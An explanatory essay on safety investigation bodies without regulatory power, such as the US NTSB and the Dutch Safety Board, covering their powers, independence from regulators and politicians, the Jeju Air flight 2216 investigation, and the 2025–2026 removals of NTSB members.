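# Safety Investigation Bodies Without Regulatory Power: Their Design and the Role of Outside Parties

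## What a safety investigation body is

A safety investigation body is a standing public body that finds out why accidents happened and recommends changes, but has no power to regulate or punish. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as significant events in commercial space and on railways, transit systems, highways, waterways and pipelines.

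Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB must establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents in its remit. Probable cause here means the NTSB's formal statement of why an accident happened, which either its Board adopts by a vote or an office director approves under delegated authority. (In American criminal law, the same term means grounds for an arrest or a search, but the NTSB does not investigate crimes.) The NTSB then issues safety recommendations, which are published requests for a named body to make a specific change. That body may refuse.

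The NTSB cannot write rules, ground fleets, fine railways for bad maintenance, charge drivers or award damages. In *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a briefing for Congress, Elias (2006) attributed the agency's influence to its reputation for thorough work, since no statute obliges anyone to adopt its recommendations.

These bodies do, however, have strong legal powers to gather evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take away wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The Dutch Safety Board has similar powers, and the maximum penalty for refusing to cooperate with it is three months in prison or a fine of €4,100, according to the Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board*.

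The NTSB does not quite fit the definition. It can impose a civil penalty for breaches of certain provisions of its own statute, although the maximum in 2021 was $1,742, a trivial sum for an airline. It also hears appeals from pilots and mariners after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Coast Guard has taken action against their certificates. Neither power lets it open a case against anyone for causing an accident.

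### One derailment, seven inquiries

Suppose a passenger train takes a curve too fast at night and derails, killing two passengers. The driver was near the end of a long shift, and the railway had twice put off installing equipment that would have braked the train automatically.

The safety investigator starts from the train's speed and asks why one tired person's lapse could derail it, why the braking equipment was late, and who agreed to the delay. If the regulator agreed to it, the investigator will have to say so, which requires functional independence, meaning separation from the regulator and operators whose conduct it may have to criticise. If a minister cut the budget for the equipment, the investigator also needs political independence, meaning protection of its findings, members and budget from elected officials and their appointees.

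A railway regulator examines whether the company broke a rule and whether the rule was good enough. It can fine the company and order every train to slow down by the next morning on the curve where an accident happened, while a safety investigator can only recommend the slowdown. In the United States, both inquiries can run at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has priority and gets first access to the wreckage and witnesses. Other federal agencies may collect their own evidence, but they have no part in deciding the probable cause.

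The police want to know whether someone committed a crime. If a saboteur had loosened the rail, the NTSB would hand the lead to the FBI, but only after the Attorney General had consulted the NTSB's chairman and notified the agency that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. Even then, the NTSB could continue its own investigation. A driver who was careless but meant no harm would not trigger the handover. Before this rule existed, the FBI took charge of the investigation into the 1987 crash of a Pacific Southwest Airlines flight in California, which killed all 43 people aboard. According to an NTSB account last reviewed in 2004, the two agencies investigated in parallel for some days, until it emerged that a former employee had shot the flight crew.

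Under the NTSB's regulations, its investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. A court, by contrast, settles a dispute between sides, such as whether a railway owes victims' families money, and how much, or whether a driver is guilty of an offence. Each side argues for the answer that suits it, and the judge or jury decides.

An audit does not require a derailment. Auditors would check whether the railway's inspection programme ran as promised and what it cost, measuring it against a standard someone else set. They could find that every inspection was done on time, even on the line where the train derailed.

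The railway will also conduct its own review. It knows its equipment and staff better than any outsider, and it can act on what it finds without waiting for anyone. But it chooses the scope, and may look no further than the driver's actions. The NTSB addresses this by requiring any company that takes part in its investigation to tell the lead investigator about any such review and hand over the findings, marking whatever the company regards as legally privileged.

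Last, the government might appoint a commission of inquiry, a temporary body that investigates one event and then dissolves. Of the alternatives, this is the most similar to a safety investigation body, and it may be better for a scandal with a long political history. Its weakness is that it has to be set up from scratch and no staff remain after it dissolves. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes public inquiries in the United Kingdom as ad hoc and often adversarial, with no formal way to track what happens to their recommendations once they disband.

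It contrasts this with the Dutch Safety Board's work on the Covid-19 pandemic. The board began in May 2020 and published three reports by October 2023, none of which took longer than 21 months. It was quick partly because it did not assign fault or try to correct the historical record. The Dutch parliament opened its own inquiry into the government's decisions, which was expected to take three years. The Institute for Government recommends the standing model only for some topics, which seems right, because people who want to know who was responsible will keep asking after the safety lessons have been identified.

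### From the first call to the final report

The imagined derailment would qualify for an NTSB investigation on two grounds, because passengers died and because it involved a passenger train. In 2024 Congress narrowed the NTSB's duty to investigate rail accidents, so the agency now chooses whether to investigate most collisions at level crossings and accidents involving trespassers. Even when the NTSB must investigate, the law lets it decide how detailed the investigation will be, and much of the early decision is about how many people to send and for how long.

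An event can be worth investigating even if nobody dies. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation has a formal category close to this, the "serious incident", which by the international definition differs from an accident "only in the result". Canadian law goes further, because the act that established the country's Transportation Safety Board defines a "marine occurrence" to include any condition that the board reasonably believes could lead to an accident if not addressed.

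Most investigations are not extensive. The Dutch Safety Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 530 reports of occurrences and 140 new investigations in 2025. Of those investigations, 125 concerned shipping or aviation incidents that the Board did not examine extensively.

The NTSB sends a "go team" to a major accident, led by an investigator-in-charge who runs the inquiry from the field to the final report. The team attends first to evidence that will not last. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests wreckage or extracts data from it, so the railway cannot take the locomotive's recorder back to its own workshop without permission. Investigators interview the driver and the signallers. A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or advocate for the witness's employer.

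Some of the evidence investigators collect is protected, which means the law keeps testimony, recordings or other material out of public view or out of court so that people will speak openly. Witnesses have broad protection in the Netherlands, where the Dutch Safety Board promises in *Increasing safety through investigation* (2023) not to pass their statements to the police or the public prosecutor.

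The fact-finding is then divided among working groups, each with one subject. At a railway accident, according to the NTSB's older account, locomotive engineers, signal specialists and track engineers lead the groups. Much of the groups' staff comes from outside the NTSB. A party is an organisation that the NTSB admits to an investigation for its technical knowledge, under signed rules. At a railway accident, the parties would probably include the railway, the drivers' union and the maker of the signalling. The party system is the NTSB's practice of establishing facts in working groups staffed partly by parties. The practical reason for it is the caseload, which the NTSB, in *The Investigative Process*, puts at about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other modes.

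After about a month, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report, which contains facts from the scene but no analysis. In *Media Resources*, the NTSB asks journalists not to guess at the cause from this report. Later, each group's leader writes a factual report of the group's findings, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the docket. In a major case, the agency may also hold a public hearing, where subpoenaed witnesses testify under oath.

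From this point, NTSB staff alone analyse the facts and draft the report. The parties can submit their own proposed findings, causes and recommendations, which go into the docket. The Dutch Safety Board is more open at this stage. It sends its draft to those involved, gives them several weeks to point out factual errors, and publishes its response to their comments with the final report.

The director of the relevant NTSB office then approves some drafts under delegated authority, without a Board vote. Others go to a public meeting of the Board's five members, who vote on the probable cause, any changes to the staff's draft and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024). Companies and bereaved families may watch the meeting but cannot address the members.

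The NTSB aims to finish its reports within 12 to 24 months. Since 2024, if a report is not complete two years after the accident, the agency has had to explain the delay to committees of both houses of Congress and update them on its progress every 90 days until the report is finished.

An investigation body can issue recommendations before any of this is finished. After a fuel tank explosion broke up TWA flight 800 in 1996, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation on explosive vapour in fuel tanks that same year, four years before its final report. After the derailment, the body could similarly call within weeks for automatic braking on sharp curves, before it knew who had delayed it and why.

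### Where the model came from

American accident investigation began inside the government departments that ran or promoted transport. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces it to 1926, when Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of aircraft accidents. A bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. The NTSB opened on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from that bureau, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. Congress hoped that one organisation covering every mode of transport would improve safety more than separate agencies could.

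But it placed the new agency inside the new Department of Transportation, alongside the regulators whose work the NTSB would have to judge. The arrangement lasted eight years. Congress concluded that an investigator needs to be separate from every other agency, and it took the NTSB out of the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The change took effect on 1 April 1975.

For air accidents there is also an international standard, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO's Council adopted the first version in 1951, but ICAO added the principles now associated with the model gradually. A provision on the objective of an investigation dates from the 1970s, and the rule separating investigations from proceedings over blame dates from 1994. ICAO added the duty of every state to set up an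 accident investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities only in 2016, four decades after the NTSB left the Department of Transportation.

Under the current edition of Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. The state where the accident happened investigates, though it may delegate the work to another state or a regional organisation. ICAO does not normally take part, as its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home state, may each appoint an accredited representative to take part on their behalf. If a French-built aircraft of an Irish airline crashed in Kenya, Kenya would investigate, and France and Ireland could each send a representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for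 witnesses and join the discussion of causes, which is more than the NTSB allows its parties.

IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, gives a twelve-month deadline for the final report, but only "if possible". A state that misses the deadline must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also covered remotely piloted aircraft that have certification or operator authorisation under ICAO's standards.

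Under Annex 13, a state may decide what else its investigators cover and where in government to place them. Canada's TSB and the Dutch Safety Board differ from the NTSB in these respects.

| Body | What it investigates | Place in government | Who issues the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, United States | All civil aviation accidents; significant rail, transit, highway, marine, pipeline and commercial space events | Independent agency, outside the Department of Transportation since 1975 | The five-member Board by vote, or an office director under delegated authority |
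| TSB, Canada | Transport occurrences, including those involving ships and pipelines | Separate from other departments; reports to Parliament through the President of the King's Privy Council | The Board |
| Dutch Safety Board, Netherlands | Certain aviation, shipping, rail and petrochemical occurrences by duty; almost anything else by choice | Independent administrative body, funded mainly by the government | The Board, which has three permanent members |

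The Dutch Safety Board has by far the widest remit of the three. In 2025 its investigations covered migrant workers' safety, children in the asylum system, and the collapse of a tower in Valkenburg. When it can choose what to investigate, it considers how serious the matter is, how much there is to learn, and whether somebody else is already investigating.

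## Why investigators are kept apart from regulators

Supporters of functional independence make four claims. A regulator's decisions may be among the causes of an accident, and a body that investigates its own conduct will tend to go easy on itself. People also speak more openly to someone who cannot punish them, and a body with one task becomes skilled at it. Critics answer that the regulator holds much of the expertise, that two bodies duplicate work, and that everyone is free to ignore an investigator who cannot make rules.

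### The regulator as a possible cause

Regulators approve designs, license operators, grant exemptions and decide how often to inspect. An accident in a regulated industry therefore usually has some regulatory decision in its history, even if that decision was reasonable. According to Elias, the NTSB left the Department of Transportation because the public could suspect a conflict of interest while the agency was part of the department.

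Separating the two roles only when the regulator is implicated would require someone to make that judgment early, often before there is much evidence. American marine investigations come close to this arrangement, and the regulator helps set the standards for that judgment. The Coast Guard both regulates shipping and investigates accidents at sea, and the NTSB's usual priority over other federal investigators does not extend to major marine casualties. A note in the U.S. Code records that in 2000 Congress told the two agencies to rewrite their agreement on such cases, to clarify when the NTSB would lead, and to develop standards for deciding when an accident raised significant issues about the Coast Guard's own safety functions.

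An investigator inside the regulator could go easy on it without being dishonest. An engineer who approved a design probably believes it is sound, and may never think to test it. But this bias is hard to demonstrate from outside, and an internal body can have some protection against it. Japan's board has remained attached to the transport ministry. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board (2026), its members deliberate and vote on each report, then submit it to the transport minister and publish it at the same time, which makes it harder for a minister to suppress an unwelcome finding.

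Public distrust is easier to demonstrate than bias, and it does damage even when the investigators' findings are correct. If bereaved families believe that a ministry has cleared itself, a technically correct report will do little to resolve their doubts.

### Candour and skill

A pilot who tells an FAA inspector that she misread an instrument may lose her licence, but the NTSB has no power to take it away. She therefore seems likely to tell an NTSB investigator more, although nobody can measure how much witnesses leave out.

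Separation is not enough to reassure people, however. Elias reports that pilots' unions strongly opposed the NTSB's proposal for cockpit video recorders, partly because they feared that others would misuse the footage despite the legal protections. Where such evidence ends up depends on the rules on disclosure and court use as much as on who investigates.

Another argument for separation is that it builds investigative skill. Major accidents are rare, and a regulator's engineer might work on one or two in a career. A standing investigation body works on accidents all the time and can train people to interpret wreckage and recorder data.

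But the regulator has information that the investigator lacks. Its staff approved the aircraft and hold the files, and it collects information about flights that did not crash. Fuller's *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* describes the NTSB as a check on those who oversee safety, but one that for years could not see voluntary incident reports or routine flight data. It could explain one crash in detail and still be unable to tell whether the crash was isolated or part of a pattern. The FAA, the NTSB, industry and labour groups eventually agreed to give the NTSB information distilled from the databases that hold these reports and flight data.

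That agreement suggests that an investigator can use much of a regulator's knowledge without becoming part of it. However, an investigator that needs an agreement to see the data depends on the regulator to keep to it.

### Duplication, and the risk of being ignored

The investigator and the regulator may well interview the same train driver about the same derailment. Some of this duplication is wasteful, and Title 49 requires the agencies to exchange information promptly to limit it. But some is deliberate, because the regulator needs facts quickly to decide whether to stop the trains, while the investigator needs an account that does not depend on the regulator's.

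A more serious risk is that regulators will ignore investigators' recommendations. When the NTSB revised its procedures, the American Trucking Associations asked it to attach a cost-benefit analysis to its recommendations. The group argued that regulators cannot adopt rules that fail a cost-benefit test, so even worthwhile proposals get lost in a long list that nobody has costed. The NTSB refused in *Investigation Procedures* (2017), replying that its recommendations are often broad, that a proper analysis needs specialists and a specific rule to cost, and that doing the work twice would delay urgent advice.

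The truckers were probably right that proposals without cost estimates are easier to turn down. But if the NTSB had to estimate the cost of every proposal, it would be doing much of the regulator's job, and it might stop proposing changes it expected the regulator to find too expensive. When the two are separate, the investigator identifies what would have prevented the accident, and the regulator decides in public whether the change is worth making.

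Sometimes the regulator has good reason to refuse a recommendation. The NTSB wanted airlines to require child seats for passengers under two. The FAA opposed this because parents would have to buy an extra ticket and some would drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous. Refusals have not been the norm, at least by Elias's count, in which about 83% of the more than 12,000 recommendations from 1967 to 2006 led to acceptable improvements. Delay was a more persistent complaint than refusal.

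After 2003 the NTSB tried to reduce the delay through an initiative called "Safety With A Team", in which it worked more closely with the Transportation Department's agencies while drafting recommendations. Critics said this would weaken the recommendations because investigators would learn to avoid asking for anything difficult. Neither side was obviously wrong. An investigator can find out from a regulator whether a proposal is technically possible without letting the regulator choose the wording, but it is hard to keep the two separate in a meeting.

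### "Non-regulatory" does not mean powerless

Although the NTSB cannot force a railway to improve its maintenance, it can force the railway to produce its maintenance records.

The NTSB needs this power because people will not always cooperate voluntarily. A manufacturer facing lawsuits, for example, has reasons to withhold a test result no matter who asks for it. The NTSB's main powers are in chapter 11 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, and its regulations describe how it uses them.

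| Power | Section of Title 49 | What the NTSB may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | 1113 | Hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, demand testimony and evidence | It must ask a federal court to enforce the demand |
| Entry and inspection | 1134 | Enter the accident site; inspect related records, processes and facilities | Investigators must show credentials, and inspect records at reasonable hours |
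| Testing | 1134 | Decide who tests the evidence, which test they use and who watches | Tests must not interfere unnecessarily with transport services |
| Priority | 1131 | Go ahead of other federal investigations | Major marine casualties and suspected intentional crimes |

Control over testing matters because some tests destroy the evidence. If a manufacturer cuts open a failed valve in its own laboratory, nobody else can examine the valve as it was.

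The NTSB's investigations have priority over those of other federal agencies, but that priority is limited. In 2014 the NTSB proposed that staff of other federal agencies should contact its investigator-in-charge before they questioned a witness or gathered evidence. The Department of Transportation accepted that the NTSB had priority, but objected that the NTSB could not approve other agencies' investigations in advance. It pointed out that its regulators might reach the scene first and might need evidence at once to remove an imminent hazard. Title 49 also preserves other agencies' authority to investigate matters within their jurisdiction.

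The NTSB conceded on the wording and redrafted the rule to follow the statute more closely. This was sensible, because the purpose of an inquiry is to improve safety, and an investigator who made a regulator wait for permission while a dangerous train was still running would be putting the inquiry first.

If a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it suspects an intentional criminal act, the NTSB must work with that agency to preserve the evidence, even before the Attorney General gives the notice that transfers the lead to the FBI.

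### Jeju Air flight 2216

South Korea had a specialised investigation board, but it was part of the ministry responsible for airports. On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 arriving from Bangkok landed on its belly at Muan International Airport, overran the runway and hit a concrete embankment supporting a localizer, an antenna that helps aircraft line up with the runway. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. An early report found that birds had struck both engines, but that finding did not explain why a concrete structure was in the aircraft's path.

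The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport supervised the airport's facilities. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board, which was part of the same ministry, had to determine whether those facilities had made the crash deadlier. The board's chairman had run air traffic at the ministry, and one of its standing members was also the ministry's head of aviation policy.

Six days after the Muan Airport crash, the families, who called the existing arrangement a "self-investigation", demanded that ministry personnel leave the investigation or that a separate body take it over. The minister announced on 7 January 2025 that the chairman would resign and that the aviation policy chief would take no further part, Asia Business Daily reported in *Investigation of Muan Airport Disaster 'Excluding Ministry of Land Officials'*.

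This removed the most obvious conflicts, but the board still depended on the ministry. The board had no budget of its own, so the ministry commissioned the study of what would have happened without the embankment. Kim (2025), in *The 12/29 Passenger Plane Disaster*, called the resulting distrust "entirely predictable". Jeju Air told Kim that if it simulated the embankment's effect, people would probably accuse it of investigating itself to escape blame.

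In December 2025 parliament opened an inquiry into the crash. Its remit included whether government agencies had covered up or played down findings from the official investigation, according to The Star's *Parliament passes Bill to launch probe into 2024 Jeju Air crash* (2025). Police also searched the board. Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure* reports that they obtained a warrant because the law allowed the board to hand over internal documents only voluntarily. They had not booked any board official as a suspect at that point, but a witness who had spoken to the board in confidence would still have had reason to worry.

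The police case against the ministry is the best evidence that the families' suspicion was reasonable. In the two days after the crash, the ministry told reporters that the localizer complied with the rules because it stood outside the runway's end safety area. Police allege that officials knew it did not comply and left out a paragraph of the same guideline requiring every obstacle on airport grounds to break on impact. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven officials face charges over 'intentional omissions' in Jeju crash press materials*, police also found an internal ministry document from January 2025 that advised checking whether the concrete had been unavoidable and, if not, admitting its illegality "at an appropriate time".

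In August 2026, police referred seven officials to prosecutors over allegations about the ministry's press materials, not the board's findings. If the allegations are true, the ministry was defending its own conduct while the board investigating that conduct answered to the ministry.

The reform moved the board from the ministry to a place under the Prime Minister. Parliament passed the law in January 2026, and it took effect on 28 February. OhmyNews' *항철위 국무조정실 이관에... 유가족들 이제는 성역 없는 진상규명 필요* reported that day that the families wanted further changes. They asked the board to discard its existing findings and start again, to give families a formal role, and to replace its members. They also wanted permanent posts for investigators, many of whom were on fixed-term contracts.

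The demand for better staffing was well founded. The board had collected the wreckage over two days in January 2025 without properly checking it for human remains. It then left the wreckage in sacks and nets under tarpaulins on an airport road for about 14 months, although the rules required secure storage out of the weather. SBS's *유족이 호미 들고 찾은 유해…뒤늦게 시작된 재수색* reports that investigators who reopened the sacks found remains, including a shin bone more than 25 centimetres long. A government review sought reprimands for 12 people, six of them board officials, according to KBS World's *Investigators Blame Poor Leadership for Inadequate Recovery Efforts*.

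The ministry's control is unlikely to explain all of this. The board worked in only one field and still handled basic evidence badly. Specialization does not produce skill unless someone also pays for experienced staff and proper storage, so moving the board could not fix the problem by itself.

The move also caused delay. The law ended all sitting members' terms, which Kim had warned might slow the inquiry. A new chairman, the aerospace professor Choi Ki-young, took office only on 17 July 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*.

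A country that waits for a disaster before separating its investigator from its regulator has to rebuild the institution during its most important case. By 18 November 2026, nearly two years after the crash, the board was still settling its factual report, which it planned to explain to the families before the end of the year. SBS's *제주항공 참사 조사 결과 연내 보고…한 총리 유족과 소통* reported that Prime Minister Han Seong-sook acknowledged that day that the government had not done enough to resolve the families' doubts.

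South Korea is now extending the idea beyond aviation and railways. A new Framework Act on Life and Safety creates a national accident investigation commission, also under the Prime Minister, to examine the causes of accidents and the official response, according to 머니투데이's *'세월호 참사' 12년만에…국민 '안전권' 명시한 '생명안전기본법' 제정* (2026). OhmyNews' *대전참여연대 생명안전법 시행, 참사 정보부터 공개하라* reports that the Act took effect on 3 December 2026, but the commission will not start until 3 June 2027.

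Nigeria made a similar move in March 2026, when its president had the country's safety investigation bureau report directly to the presidency instead of the aviation minister. Omobola recalls in *Presidency takes direct control of Nigerian Safety Investigation Bureau* that the ministry had argued against this the year before. Both the South Korean and the Nigerian reforms address the regulator's influence by bringing the investigator closer to the head of the government, who may also have something to lose from its findings. A plan for England's health investigator would instead move it into a regulator.

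### The FAA's guaranteed place

The NTSB left the Department of Transportation half a century ago, but the department still takes part in its aviation investigations. Section 1132 of the U.S. Code, *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, requires the NTSB to provide for the Secretary of Transportation's participation when the Secretary's duties make it necessary. In practice this means the FAA, which is part of the department. The FAA is therefore a party by law, while companies and unions are parties only if the NTSB admits them.

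The FAA certifies aircraft, supervises airlines and employs air traffic controllers. An investigation of a serious airline accident is likely to examine at least one of those functions. It is awkward that FAA staff may then sit in the working groups that establish the facts about their own agency.

There are good reasons to include FAA staff in crash investigations. If a crash exposes a dangerous fault, only the FAA can order airlines to ground the aircraft, and it should not have to wait for a published report to learn of the fault. Its specialists may also be the only people outside the manufacturer who know the design well. And the law keeps the FAA out of the decision on probable cause.

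The arrangement is harder to reconcile with the argument about candour. In its comments on the 2017 rule, United Airlines pointed out that the FAA can use what it learns in an NTSB investigation for its own safety work, which United said often leads to disciplinary action against individual employees or the company. A pilot who speaks freely because the NTSB cannot act against her licence may therefore be speaking in front of the FAA, which can. United asked the NTSB to add to its regulations parts of an existing agreement with the FAA about such information. Business aviation operators worried instead that the NTSB's priority would interfere with the FAA's safety work.

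The NTSB has criticised the FAA even though the FAA takes part in its investigations. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA's head said his agency did not disagree with any of the NTSB's conclusions, according to Medill on the Hill. But six months after the final report, Homendy was still pressing for action (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). The FAA's public admission is reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether a working group overlooked something earlier because an FAA member steered it elsewhere.

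Title 49 also lets the NTSB set up a special board of inquiry, made up of one NTSB member and two members of the public, when an accident raises a substantial question about public safety in air transport. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11*, the public members may not have a financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident. But the President appoints them and also chooses the head of the FAA, so the board is a better safeguard against influence from the airlines than from the government.

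A more modest remedy would be for the FAA to separate the staff it sends to investigations from those who bring disciplinary cases. Where the FAA's own conduct is at issue, the NTSB could also treat the agency as a source of records and witnesses, and keep FAA staff out of the group that writes up the facts. The statute requires participation only where the Secretary's duties make it necessary, which may allow this, though the FAA would probably read it differently.

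## How investigators are protected from political pressure

The NTSB is no longer part of the Department of Transportation, but the President still nominates every member of its Board. Congress has tried to limit the President's use of this power by setting rules on who may serve, how long members stay and how they make decisions.

### The rules and the pressures behind them

Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may come from the same party, and the President must choose at least three for their technical standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction. Members serve five-year terms. The statute lets the President remove a member early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the Constitution overrides this limit. In a 2012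 presentation, Hart, then the NTSB's vice chairman, named fixed and staggered terms, party balance and technical expertise as the agency's safeguards.

| Rule | Pressure it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five members share the decision | Someone wins over a single decision-maker | Vacancies shrink the group |
| The Senate confirms nominees | A President installs a loyalist unopposed | A friendly Senate approves whoever the President sends |
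| Fixed terms | A member softens a report to keep the job | A member who wants another term still needs the President |
| Staggered terms | A new President replaces the whole Board at once | Early departures bunch the vacancies together |
| No more than three members from one party | One party fills every seat and nobody inside objects | Three votes are still a majority |
| Technical expertise for at least three | A President hands out seats as rewards | Two seats need no technical background |
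| Removal only for cause | A President fires a member over an unwelcome finding | Courts may refuse to enforce the limit |
| Budget requests go to Congress | The White House cuts a request before legislators see it | The request repeats the President's figure |
| Votes in public | Members quietly trade away a finding | Members can talk beforehand in private |

The party limit caps how many members can come from one party but does not reserve seats for the opposition, so a President can appoint independents (one sat on the Board in 1973) or leave seats empty.

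The expertise rule also allows a wide range of backgrounds. Soon after the 1974 Act, President Ford nominated Kay Bailey, a Texas state legislator. Her biography in a U.S. Senate hearing record lists some pipeline cases among her legal work, membership of a mass transit committee and time as a television station's political correspondent. John DeLeeuw, who joined the Board in 2026, has a much more technical background. Ryan's *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat* describes him as a Boeing 787 captain with more than 19,000 flight hours who managed safety at American Airlines and had represented a party in NTSB investigations for over a decade. Expertise of that kind usually comes from the industries the Board investigates, so a rule that keeps out political appointees may bring in people with ties to those industries.

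NTSB members vote in public because the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal law, requires agencies led by boards to hold open meetings. In Interpilot (2017), an airline pilots' magazine, the NTSB said these meetings support its political independence. A member who wants to remove a criticism of the FAA has to do it in front of journalists and bereaved families. But the law lets members discuss some matters in private, and they may well know the result of a vote before the meeting starts.

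These rules do little to limit the President's influence through the chair, whom the President nominates to that post separately. News21, a student journalism project, reported in 2010 that the chair has no extra vote and no power over the other members, but oversees the agency's finances, guides its staff during investigations and reports directly to the White House. A President with a compliant chair could therefore influence how thoroughly the NTSB investigates an accident without swaying any member's vote on its cause.

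### Two early tests

The Air Safety Board, an earlier American investigator, lasted from 1938 to 1940. A government reorganisation under President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it and moved accident investigation to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Protecting its members from dismissal would not have saved it, because the agency itself could still have been abolished.

The NTSB's independence was first tested while it was still part of the Department of Transportation. The 1966 law called the board independent and put it in the department only for administrative convenience. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that moved the board out of the department, describes how Nixon administration officials took advantage of the arrangement.

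In the first incident it describes, the FAA's administrator and deputy administrator asked the Board in October 1970 to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. They objected to an unreleased report that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 mid-air collision in which more than 80 people died. The Board refused. Its chairman, John Reed, promised the committee in 1971 that he would report any interference, but did not mention this episode. He later said he had not thought it serious.

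White House aides also pressed Reed to get rid of the Board's executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat whose work Reed praised. In January 1971 they sent over a former aide to a Republican senator; the man had no experience in aviation safety. The executive director was eventually driven out, and the former aide became "general manager" with almost the same duties. He told staff that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out", and he tried unsuccessfully to change the definition of probable cause.

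The committee considered an incident in the spring of 1973 the worst. An assistant secretary of transportation told Reed that the administration would "discipline" Republican members if the Board's annual report included material it disliked, and Reed passed the message on.

In their letters to the committee, the members differed on what Reed had passed on. Reed wrote that the dispute concerned only whether the annual report should again question the Board's place inside the department, and that he was later told by phone to ignore the threat. William Haley, another member, remembered a broader warning to avoid public criticism of the FAA. Isabel Burgess wrote that Reed had not used the word "discipline" with her. Thayer, the Board's independent member, wrote that Reed had telephoned him partly because he would soon need reappointment.

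Burgess and Haley denied that anyone in the department had tried to influence their decisions on accident reports. Democrats controlled the committee and published its report less than two months after Nixon resigned, so they had strong reason to make the episode look as bad as possible. The best-documented pressure concerned the Board's staff and its public statements about its status. The FAA made the clearest attempt to change an accident report, but failed.

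Still, once members had heard that criticising the FAA might bring reprisals, the threat could have affected later reports without anyone repeating it or giving an order about a particular crash. The Board had warned in its 1971 annual report that appearing to lack independence was nearly as harmful as losing it.

The committee's bill also addressed the appointment rules. Under the 1966 law, the President could choose a new chairman "from time to time", and members needed no particular qualifications. Because the chairman could lose his post at any time, it was hard for him to refuse when the White House asked him to pass on a threat.

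### The removals of 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2025 a White House personnel official dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, in a brief email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown, a Democrat appointed by President Biden, had not finished his five-year term. Experts at the time could not remember a similar firing at the NTSB. The White House later said it fired him because of performance, not bias, according to WTOP News' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026).

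Trump removed a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. Inman had worked at the Department of Transportation during Trump's first term and had been the NTSB's first on-scene spokesman after the 2025 collision near Washington. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the NTSB's meetings. He denied all of it and called his removal a "political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*.

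A simple partisan motive does not explain either removal very well. Two other Democrats stayed on the Board after Brown left, as his lawyers pointed out in a second lawsuit, which argued that Trump had removed Brown, the Board's only Black member, because of his race (The New Republic, *Trump Sued for Firing Most of the Black Officials in Government*). *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reports that Inman's removal left the Board with two members from each party. This ended the majority Republicans had gained only days earlier, when DeLeeuw took Brown's old seat.

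The accusations against Inman, if true, might have justified removing him even under the statute. But a for-cause rule lets a dismissed member make the government prove such accusations in court. Without it, an official can lose their job for missing meetings or for offending the President, and the public may never find out which was the reason.

Brown sued in June 2025. Judge Dabney Friedrich paused his main claim while the Supreme Court considered a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court struck down the limit on removing FTC commissioners and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent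 that had protected them.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to dismiss at will any officer who exercises part of it. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court. The three dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that early Americans disagreed about it much more than the majority claimed.

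The NTSB was a harder case because it does not regulate the industries it investigates. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that Board members mostly do work like that of legislators and judges and have no substantial executive power. The Supreme Court had previously recognised an exception for such expert boards. In *Slaughter* it declined to define the limits of executive power, which might have left some room for Brown's argument. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Chief Justice Roberts's examples of offices without such power were courts and the Federal Reserve.

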